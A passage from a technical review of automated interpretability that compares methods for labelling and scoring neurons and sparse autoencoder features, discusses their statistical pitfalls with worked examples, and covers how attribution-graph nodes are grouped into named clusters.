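| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% | 1,500 |

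With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label ranked first more often than any single revision, but this doesn't show that revision is useless. Revisions of the same label are often similar, so their scores probably rise and fall together, which would put the figure expected by chance somewhat below 80%. Comparing the one-shot label directly with the final revision would be more informative.

InterpAgent rewrites a label to improve it on the metrics where it scores worst, then ranks it on the same set of seven metrics, so we should expect its rank to improve somewhat even if the label becomes no more accurate. A flaw in any metric also affects both the revision and the ranking. For example, to compute one metric, InterpAgent highlights one or two random tokens in an activating passage and asks a language model whether these are the tokens the label describes. A yes raises the label's score. Random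 tokens will often be irrelevant, so a vague label can score higher than a precise one. Steering would be a more independent check, and InterpAgent can do it, but by default the result doesn't count towards the ranking.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran a test that doesn't depend on ranking. They took 14 neurons from a small transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, wrote a label for each, and checked the labels' predictions against the neurons' real activations on new prompts. The predictions were right 75% of the time on average, and 12 of the 14 labels did better than chance. The label for a neuron that responds to try/except blocks was right every time, and the one for class definitions was right 69% of the time. They had chosen these neurons because each responded strongly to one category of Python syntax, so most neurons in ordinary language models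 are probably harder to label.

Revision can also add false detail. For another Gemma 2 feature, the one-shot label was "Terms related to medical research and methodologies". The revised labels referred to pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms, and none ranked above the original. The best label, "Coding snippets and equations", came from a separate part of InterpAgent that searches for features. InterpAgent also flagged the feature as polysemantic, which is more useful than an unqualified label that covers half of what the feature does.

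With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent makes 13 calls per feature, which cost about $0.006 in total. That is roughly 30 times the price of a one-shot label but still cheap enough for thousands of features. The explainers in the main experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may write better tests.

### Do most neurons have one job to name?

A short label only works if a few words can describe what the component does. Sparse autoencoders became popular because most researchers thought that neurons usually can't be described this way. In his essay, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that this view was largely mistaken. He started the 2023 labelling project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

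The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in a model like Qwen can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and the two can have different effects, so Cammarata counts each "neuron pole" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

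He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to related things. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, but if they also saw "diy", they might conclude that it has one function that developed in an unusual way.

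The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron comes from an image model and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

Hindustan Times reports a second audit, of GPT-2 XL, in which Cammarata judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. The 2023 figure was 1.7%, but it measures something different. Sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

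The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations in the 2023 project captured more than half the variance in activations for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. A neuron counted only if it was describable, GPT-4 found a good description in one attempt, and a simulator turned that description into accurate predictions. A neuron with one clear role would be left out if GPT-4 missed that role, or if GPT-4 described it correctly but the simulator misjudged how strongly the neuron responds to different examples.

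Cammarata's 70% and 90% instead depend on his judgement of whether a neuron's responses belong together. He had much better AI tools than GPT-4 to help him judge, and he counted related offshoots as part of one job. The 90% also comes from a newer and larger model. Counting positive and negative poles separately means that a neuron with a different job at each pole isn't penalised for having two. thezvi therefore concludes that 1.7% and 90% are not a like-for-like comparison. Rerunning the 2023 test on GPT-2 XL with a current explainer and simulator would show how much automatic labelling itself has improved.

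Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He writes that the share of single-job neurons depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. He included a number mainly because early readers of the essay wanted one.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still looked polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He was also concerned that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, Hindustan Times reports.

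I think the looseness objection is serious, because a determined reader can find a common theme in almost any set of examples.

The safeguard is to use the theme to predict responses to new examples. "Pointed shapes" passes this kind of test in the Hindustan Times account. The image neuron also fires for pool tables, which few people would have guessed from "cats and cars", but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

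Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published a technical companion to the essay on 10 November 2026. They group a neuron's activations by which other neurons drive them and how later parts of the network use the output, and call each group a mode. They report that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect, but acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

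In the companion paper, AI agents ran the experiments and wrote the descriptions, so it bears more directly on automatic labelling than the essay does. A judge model given a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, most of which is unrelated to any given neuron, so even an overly broad label could score well. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate activations token by token. In the high-activation range, the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions therefore contain information about what neurons do when strongly active, but the result doesn't extend to weak activations.

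Shone and Dunlap, in work done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, approached the question by looking at what neurons output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90% either, because it measures what a neuron adds at one moment, not the range of texts that activate it. The "John" neuron has one job by this measure, even though a list of the passages that activate it would look like a mixture.

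In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then used such neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their top passages, their automatic descriptions and the tokens they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The automatic descriptions, combined with the passages and tokens, were thus good enough to find useful neurons, which is easier than describing exactly what each one does.

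## Scoring a label

Scoring methods treat a label as a prediction of when its component will activate. In most of them, a language model called the scorer reads the label and some text, but not the activations, and guesses how the component responds.

### Six scoring methods

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in the 2023 labelling project. Paulo and colleagues added five more methods, four of them as alternatives that require less compute.

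| Method | What the scorer receives | What it predicts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | The label and a passage | The activation at each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | The label and a mix of activating and silent passages | Which passages activate the component | Accuracy, F1 or AUROC |
| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Which passages have the right tokens marked | Accuracy, F1 or AUROC |
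| Surprisal | A passage, once with the label and once with a dummy label | The words of the passage | AUROC of the improvement due to the label |
| Embedding similarity | The label and the passages, as vectors | Nothing; similarity to the label ranks the passages | AUROC |
| Intervention | Text that the model wrote with and without steering | The label | Increase in the label's log-probability |

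In simulation, the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a, taken over all tokens i:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²].

Suppose a feature has the label "places in Texas", and its activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The second token is "Dallas" and the third is "Texas". A simulator that predicts 0, 5, 10 and 0 gets a correlation of 0.87. Doubling all its predictions would not change the correlation, because correlation does not depend on scale.

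In detection scoring, a model uses a neuron's label to predict only whether each passage activates the neuron. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, GPT-4o mini describes a neuron from its top passages, then uses the description to sort 20 new passages, ten activating and ten silent. The score is the share it sorts correctly, averaged over 100 neurons. The paper's sparse model scored 0.866, and a dense model with the same loss scored 0.605. Guessing would score 0.5.

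Fuzzing is closer to simulation, because the scorer has to judge individual tokens. Running it alongside detection is useful because a label that names the right word, but not the contexts in which the feature responds to it, can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

For surprisal, a language model computes the probability of a passage x after reading the label, and again after reading a fixed dummy label:

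gain(x) = log p(x | label) − log p(x | dummy label).

A good label should help more with activating passages than with silent ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher gain than a randomly chosen silent one, so 0.5 is chance. Embedding similarity also gives an AUROC, but it ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the label's vector.

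Intervention scoring concerns the effect of a component on the output. The model under study writes text normally and with the feature steered, and the scorer computes how probable the label is after reading each:

S = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | normal text).

If steering raises the label's log-probability from −23 to −20, S is 3, and the label has become about 20 times more probable. Very strong steering can force the model to produce the same output every time, which makes almost any feature look easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at a fixed steering strength, measured as the average KL divergence between the steered and normal next-token probabilities.

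Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, costs an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer can predict all tokens at once and $18,700 if it must predict them one at a time. Embedding similarity costs about $50.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages of text. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The correlations for surprisal and embedding similarity were only 0.34 and 0.32, so these scores are better suited to filtering out bad labels than to accepting good ones.

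Papers don't always use these names for the same calculation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compute their "surprisal" score from a language model's ratings of how well each passage fits the label, not from token probabilities. They rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1, and the score is (average rating of activating passages − average rating of controls + 1) / 2. If every activating passage got 0.7 and every control got 0.6, this score would be 0.55, but a real AUROC would be a perfect 1.

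### Why 90% accuracy can mean 8% precision

Suppose a scorer is given 50 texts that activate a feature and 50 that don't. Using the label, it marks 45 of the first group and 5 of the second as activating. It classifies 90% of each group correctly, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 90%.

Now suppose the feature fires on 1% of real texts, and apply the label to 10,000 of them.

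- 100 texts activate the feature, and the label picks out 90% of them, or 90.
- 9,900 texts don't, and the label picks out 10% of them, or 990.
- The label picks out 1,080 texts in total, of which 90 activate the feature. That is 8.3%.

This last figure is the label's precision. In general, if the feature fires on a share π of texts, and the label picks out a share t of the activating texts and a share f of the others,

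precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The 1% figure is high for a sparse autoencoder feature. Paulo and colleagues write that activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each feature. At 0.01%, only about one in every 1,100 texts picked out using the same label would activate the feature.

Some scores change when the texts appear in their natural proportions, while others stay the same.

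| Score | On the 100 test texts | On 10,000 texts in natural proportions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between prediction and firing | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on how rare the feature is. Plain accuracy is worse, since a label that never predicted activation would be correct on about 99% of the natural sample. F1 and correlation do drop, but only if researchers compute them on natural proportions. Detection and fuzzing tests usually contain equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, or a similar artificial mix, so their results don't show the problem whichever metric researchers use.

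Researchers already know roughly how often a feature fires, because they recorded its activations to write the label, so they could put that rate into the formula above. Measuring f is harder, because it has to be very small for a rare feature. If a label makes no mistakes on 50 silent texts, its true error rate could still be about 6%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the feature fires on 1% of texts, as few as one in seven of the texts the label picks out would then actually make it fire. With the ten silent texts in *Sparse Transformer*, that limit is 26% for any single neuron, although averaging over 100 neurons gives a much better estimate for the model as a whole.

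Low precision matters less if someone consults the label only when the feature is already active, as on the Dallas prompt. But low precision often means that the label is too broad to explain why the feature activated on that prompt and not on similar ones.

### Testing the metrics with deliberately bad labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics by making good descriptions worse. They started with a neuron and a list of the inputs that fit its correct description. To imitate a description that is too specific, they randomly removed half the inputs from the list. To imitate one that is too general, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long. A reasonable metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons, in experiments on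 real vision and language models and in simulations of ideal neurons.

These are some of the results from real models, as the percentage of neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Too specific | Too general | Passed overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall (share of activating inputs that fit the description) | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
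| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

Cosine similarity and intersection over union also passed. The failures came mainly from rare concepts. In simulations of concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall fell when the description became too general. For rarer concepts, the change in balanced accuracy and AUROC shrank towards zero, for the same reason as in the worked example.

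The two correlation rows use the same formula on different inputs. For the version that failed, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2% and 25 at random. This imitates the sampling Bills and colleagues used for simulation. Such sampling became common because a random sample contains so few activating passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random passages alone, although its sparse autoencoder features still scored above the baselines.

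Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 when computed over all inputs, the highest result, and 0.66 when computed over top and random inputs.

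They recommend using metrics that pass and not relying on any of the others alone. Using the passing metrics is expensive for rare features. A feature that fires on 0.01% of passages would fire on about one in a random sample of 10,000. Running detection on that many passages would cost about 59 cents per feature at Paulo and colleagues' prices, compared with 0.6 cents for the usual 100.

Another of their warnings applies to agents that write their own test prompts. If a neuron responds to all cats and its label is "black cats", prompts about black cats will activate it and prompts about cars won't, so the label will look right. Comparing the average activations on the two sets of prompts can't show that the label is too narrow. That also requires looking for passages that activate the neuron but don't fit the label. InterpAgent's effect size, Cohen's d, is such a comparison, which is a reason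 to use it together with a test on real text.

### High scores on wrong labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues showed how much top-and-random sampling can miss. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of labels from the 2023 project.

To test whether a neuron activates on what its label describes, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that match the label and put each in a sentence. To test whether it activates on anything else, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text matched the label. They checked the generated data by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

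Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the text that fitted a label failed to activate its neuron. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" didn't activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels did contain information, since the real pairs of labels and neurons got an F1 of 0.56 and random pairs got zero. But among these 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

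Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five top passages and five random ones. All the top passages contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake affects the score only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If 0.1% of passages do, the chance that at least one of the five will is

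1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The wrong label would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. More random passages would help only slowly, whereas testing "2001" directly would expose the mistake at once. For this reason, Huang and colleagues recommend choosing test examples based on the label.

Their test is also stricter than simulation because it counts any positive activation as firing, while GPT-4 wrote the labels from strong activations. Some of the "wrong" cases are probably weak responses that the labels were never meant to cover. The labels also came from an early version of the procedure, so 0.64 and 0.50 don't measure the accuracy of today's labels. However, a better explainer won't fix the sampling problem.

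### Scores from a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored labels for networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing from text, so it can't contain the mechanisms that circuit research looks for. If its features score as well as a trained network's, the score can't be evidence of such mechanisms.

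They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models and three random versions: the network before training, a network with all its weights replaced by random numbers, and one that kept only its trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output). As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random embedding for each token every time it appeared, which removed the connection between a token and its representation. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

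In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest models, random versions scored lower relative to the trained ones, consistent with earlier work where scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

The scores correctly measure how well a label predicts activations, even in a random network. Such a network still gives every occurrence of "papers" the same starting vector, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word. Heap and colleagues give an example from a network before training. The passages that activate the feature most strongly all contain "papers", and the feature is labeled as responding to that word. The label is accurate, and a scorer can use it to predict activations, but it describes the text and not a computation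 the network has learned.

To separate simple features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If a share pₜ of its total activation in the top passages falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high scores, meaning that a label could describe a response to many different tokens. In random networks, entropy tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth, and features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse labels.

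Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results against a random network and adding measures of abstractness. Entropy is only a rough measure, since the control features had high entropy without representing anything. They say the average score can't show whether sparse autoencoders find anything extra in trained networks, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing extra. For a circuit, a random baseline is most useful when the label is abstract. A random network could produce a feature that responds to "Dallas", but a feature that responds to many Texan cities and not to cities elsewhere would be hard to get from random weights.

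### Scoring the same feature twice

A score should also stay about the same when researchers repeat the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) checked this for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M and in Apertus-8B, a newer open model. The researchers changed one thing at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), or the wording of the label. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment.

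Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

An ICC near 1 means each feature keeps its score from one run to the next, while an ICC near 0 means the differences between features' scores are mostly noise. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then for Apertus.

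| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation scores for individual features changed so much when new passages were drawn from the same collection that they were almost meaningless. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Averages were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections. A paper can therefore report a stable average even when the scores of individual features change from run to run.

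A system that automatically accepts every label above some threshold would accept a different set after each draw of passages. Rewording the label had little effect on simulation and detection scores, which suggests that most of the instability comes from the passages. Fuzzing was unreliable even after rewording, although it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison.

Changing the text collection can produce real differences as well as noise, since a feature for program code will behave differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor reliability even between two general collections of web text.

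The experiments also used small samples. Each collection had 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. On Apertus, requiring ten activating examples per feature would have excluded about half of them. Larger samples should give steadier scores, but the experiments don't show how large they need to be.

As a remedy, van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check. Researchers score the same features on several random draws and treat the scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is below 0.5, or if the overlap among top-ranked features is less than twice what chance would predict. Comparing the labels from different runs takes less work but can't replace this check, because the labels' wording stayed similar even when the scores varied a lot.

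### When the explainer and the scorer share an error

The same model often writes the labels and scores them. GPT-4o mini did both in *Sparse Transformer*, as did Llama 3.1 70B in the work of Heap and colleagues. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the same setup in SAEBench, a common benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Two copies of a model, or two models trained on similar text, are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

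A mistake shared by both models doesn't automatically raise the score, because the scorer's predictions are compared with the component's real activations. Suppose both models misidentify a feature that responds only to Spanish as one that responds to all Romance languages. If the test includes Italian passages, the scorer will wrongly predict that the feature responds to them, and the score will fall. A small random sample may not include any Italian passages, so the test could miss the mistake.

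Shared errors are more dangerous when a model also writes the test. If it misses Italian as a possible exception when writing the label, it may miss it again when writing the controls. A score with no answer key offers even less protection. One of InterpAgent's seven metrics is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well a label captures the top passages. The rating model could give a high score to a plausible but wrong label if it shares the labeling model's errors.

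The two models may also use a vague word in the same unusual way. If an explainer uses "formal phrasing" for text that mostly comes from contracts, a similar scorer might pick out the contracts and get a high score. The label would still mislead a person, who would expect it to cover academic prose as well.

Errors can also lower a score. A strong explainer might correctly label the neuron that responds to "pr" in Base64 web addresses, but the label could still score badly because the scorer can't decode the addresses. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores.

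The usual safeguards are to use several judges and to score a label on held-out data, meaning passages that the explainer hasn't seen. Oikarinen and colleagues also consider held-out data essential. It prevents a label from scoring well by describing coincidences in the original passages. It doesn't help with the contract example, because the scorer would read new passages the same way.

Selecting labels by their scores can also easily remove this protection. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for labelling whole circuits, generates several labels for each group of neurons, scores them by correlation on the contexts that the explainer read, and keeps the best. The chosen label's score tends to be too high, partly because of luck. This affects any comparison with human labels, which scored about the same or lower. Scoring the chosen label again on new text would remove this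 advantage.

Using several judges helps more when their errors are more independent. If three judges each misjudge 10% of passages independently, a majority vote misjudges 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of them. If they all misjudge the same passages, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, but their agreement makes the result look more certain.

There is little evidence on how independent the models are. Paulo and colleagues found similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores with Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, but this doesn't show that the two models were right about the same passages. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, Gemini Flash scored both its own labels and GPT-4o mini's, and individual detection scores changed little, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85. Gemini probably had no large advantage on its own labels in detection, but a large advantage is more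 plausible in simulation, where the ICCs were lower.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of errors shared by the explainer and scorer. A direct test would use two models from different developers, with each model labeling the same features and scoring both sets of labels. If labels scored higher whenever the same model wrote and scored them, the difference would measure the advantage of using one model for both tasks. People could then use the same labels to predict activations on the same passages, which would also catch any misreading common to both models.

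### Predicting activity and explaining a computation

A high score on new passages shows that a scorer can use the label to predict the component's activity on that kind of text. This is informative, because most random labels would fail the test. The score doesn't show that the label is the only good description, or what the rest of the network does with the component's output.

Huang and colleagues tested whether labels identify the neurons that affect GPT-2 XL's answers. For a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is", they patched selected neurons, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about another place, and checked whether the answer changed to match. If neurons with location labels carry the location to the answer, patching them should work better than patching the same number of random neurons. On most tasks there was no clear difference, though neurons with number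 labels did somewhat better than random ones. In every case, choosing neurons by how well their activations correlated with the relevant tokens worked much better than using the labels. The network therefore did contain neurons with the expected effects, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

These labels were early and often inaccurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad labels from the limits of describing a neuron by its activity. But even a label that accurately describes when a neuron fires may not describe the neuron's effect. Huang and colleagues give the example of two neurons that respond to numbers. One is early in the network and detects a number, while the other is later and helps to compare two numbers. The label "numerical values" could score well for both.

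A low score is also hard to interpret. The explainer or the scorer may have made a mistake, or the component may be easier to describe by its effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose label had a detection score of 0.6, near chance, but steering the feature made the model produce words about reputation. Across the features they tested, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Discarding every feature with a low detection score would remove some whose effects are easy to describe.

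Intervention scoring comes closest to measuring a component's role. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, features from a trained sparse autoencoder scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Both comparisons used a trained language model, so they don't repeat Heap and colleagues' test. The score also measures a feature's overall effect on generated text, whereas a circuit describes its effects on particular other features. On the Dallas prompt, the "Texas" features are supposed to promote "say Austin" and have little effect on "say a capital", but steering with them could fill the text with references to Texas whether or not that is true.

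## Grouping and labelling a whole attribution graph

Even if every node in an attribution graph has an accurate label, hundreds of labels are hard to read. On the Dallas prompt, a reader wants one "Texas" group, not a long list of features for Texan cities, counties and newspapers. A program that forms such groups needs a rule for deciding when two components do the same job. Researchers have tried comparing the components' causes and effects, their written descriptions, and their responses to a few specially written prompts.

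### Comparing causes and effects

ADAG, the pipeline that Arora and colleagues built, gives each neuron in a circuit an attribution profile on every prompt. The profile consists of two lists of numbers. For a neuron with activation a,

input attribution from token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ,

output contribution to token j = a · ∂ℓⱼ/∂a,

where xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the prompt and ℓⱼ is the logit of the j-th candidate for the next token. The input list shows how much of the neuron's activation comes from each word of the prompt. The output list shows how much the neuron adds to each candidate answer, including any effect that passes through later layers.

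Ordinary labels can miss causes and effects that are far away in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity u of their input lists and the cosine similarity v of their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

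s = 2 · max(u, 0) · max(v, 0) / (max(u, 0) + max(v, 0)).

A harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller of its two numbers, so s is high only if both similarities are high. If either similarity is zero or negative, s is zero. ADAG averages s over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit, and uses zero if they never appear together.

Here is an example with three invented neurons on the Dallas prompt.

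| Neuron | From "state" | From "Dallas" | To "Austin" | To "Texas" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

P and Q respond to nearly the same words, so their input similarity is (1×2 + 3×4) / (√10 × √20) = 0.99. But P promotes "Austin" and Q suppresses it, so their output similarity is (2×(−2) + 1×1) / (√5 × √5) = −0.6. Their score is therefore zero. An ordinary average would give 0.2, which would weakly link two neurons that have opposing effects. P and R have a similarity of 0.99 on both lists, so their score is also 0.99.

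ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which treats the scores as the strengths of links between neurons and looks for k groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. On a set of questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. With standard clustering algorithms run on the two lists joined end to end, 10% to 23% of same-cluster pairs did. ADAG's clusters were also much more even in size.

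The clusters were not well separated, though. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer a neuron is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. All these measures except cluster size are calculated from the profiles that ADAG uses for clustering, so they can show that the algorithm did what its designers wanted, but not that the groups would help someone understand the circuit.

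After ADAG forms the clusters, a fine-tuned Llama 8B model describes what drives each cluster, and Claude Haiku 4.5 describes what the cluster promotes. For each cluster, ADAG keeps the input description and the output description that do best in simulation scoring, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two into a name of one to three words.

### Comparing descriptions or responses to test prompts

Patel and colleagues' pipeline uses GPT-5 mini to sort the features instead of measuring their similarity. The model is given the features' descriptions, the prompt and the three most likely next tokens.

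The grouping depends heavily on the instructions, which require GPT-5 mini to separate features that represent X from features that promote saying X, leave grammatical features ungrouped, and choose how fine the groups should be based on what matters for the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, several neighbouring southern states might share a group while Texas has its own. But GPT-5 mini doesn't receive the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position, so it can't distinguish features that have the same description but different effects in the circuit.

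*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by testing them on new prompts. A language model reads the original prompt, picks out its main concepts, and writes four or five short probe prompts about them with similar wording. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline then measures every feature on every probe.

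One feature in the Dallas graph shows why this helps. On the original prompt it is active on "is", so it could be a detector for that word. On the probes it is active on "is", "the" and "as", each time right before "capital", so the pipeline names it "Say (capital)".

Fixed rules then assign each feature a role, and the first rule that fits decides.

1. If the feature's strongest response falls on the same token in at least 80% of the probes, with no other peak token, it is a detector for that token.
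2. If it responds mainly to function words such as "is" and "the", and is in layer 7 or later, it promotes whatever content word comes next.
3. If its activity is spread across the whole probe, it represents a relationship.
4. Most remaining features count as detectors for a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone who disagrees with an assignment can find the threshold that caused it, which isn't possible with GPT-5 mini's judgements. But the rules are brittle. They depend on a list of 87 English function words, and the grouping became incoherent on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

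### How the results compare with human work

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with an expert's for eight groups of neurons that people had already assembled for the Dallas circuit. The expert saw the same evidence as the explainer. The researchers scored the descriptions by simulation, using each group's attribution profile instead of activations.

| Group | Inputs: model | Inputs: expert | Outputs: model | Outputs: expert |
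| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

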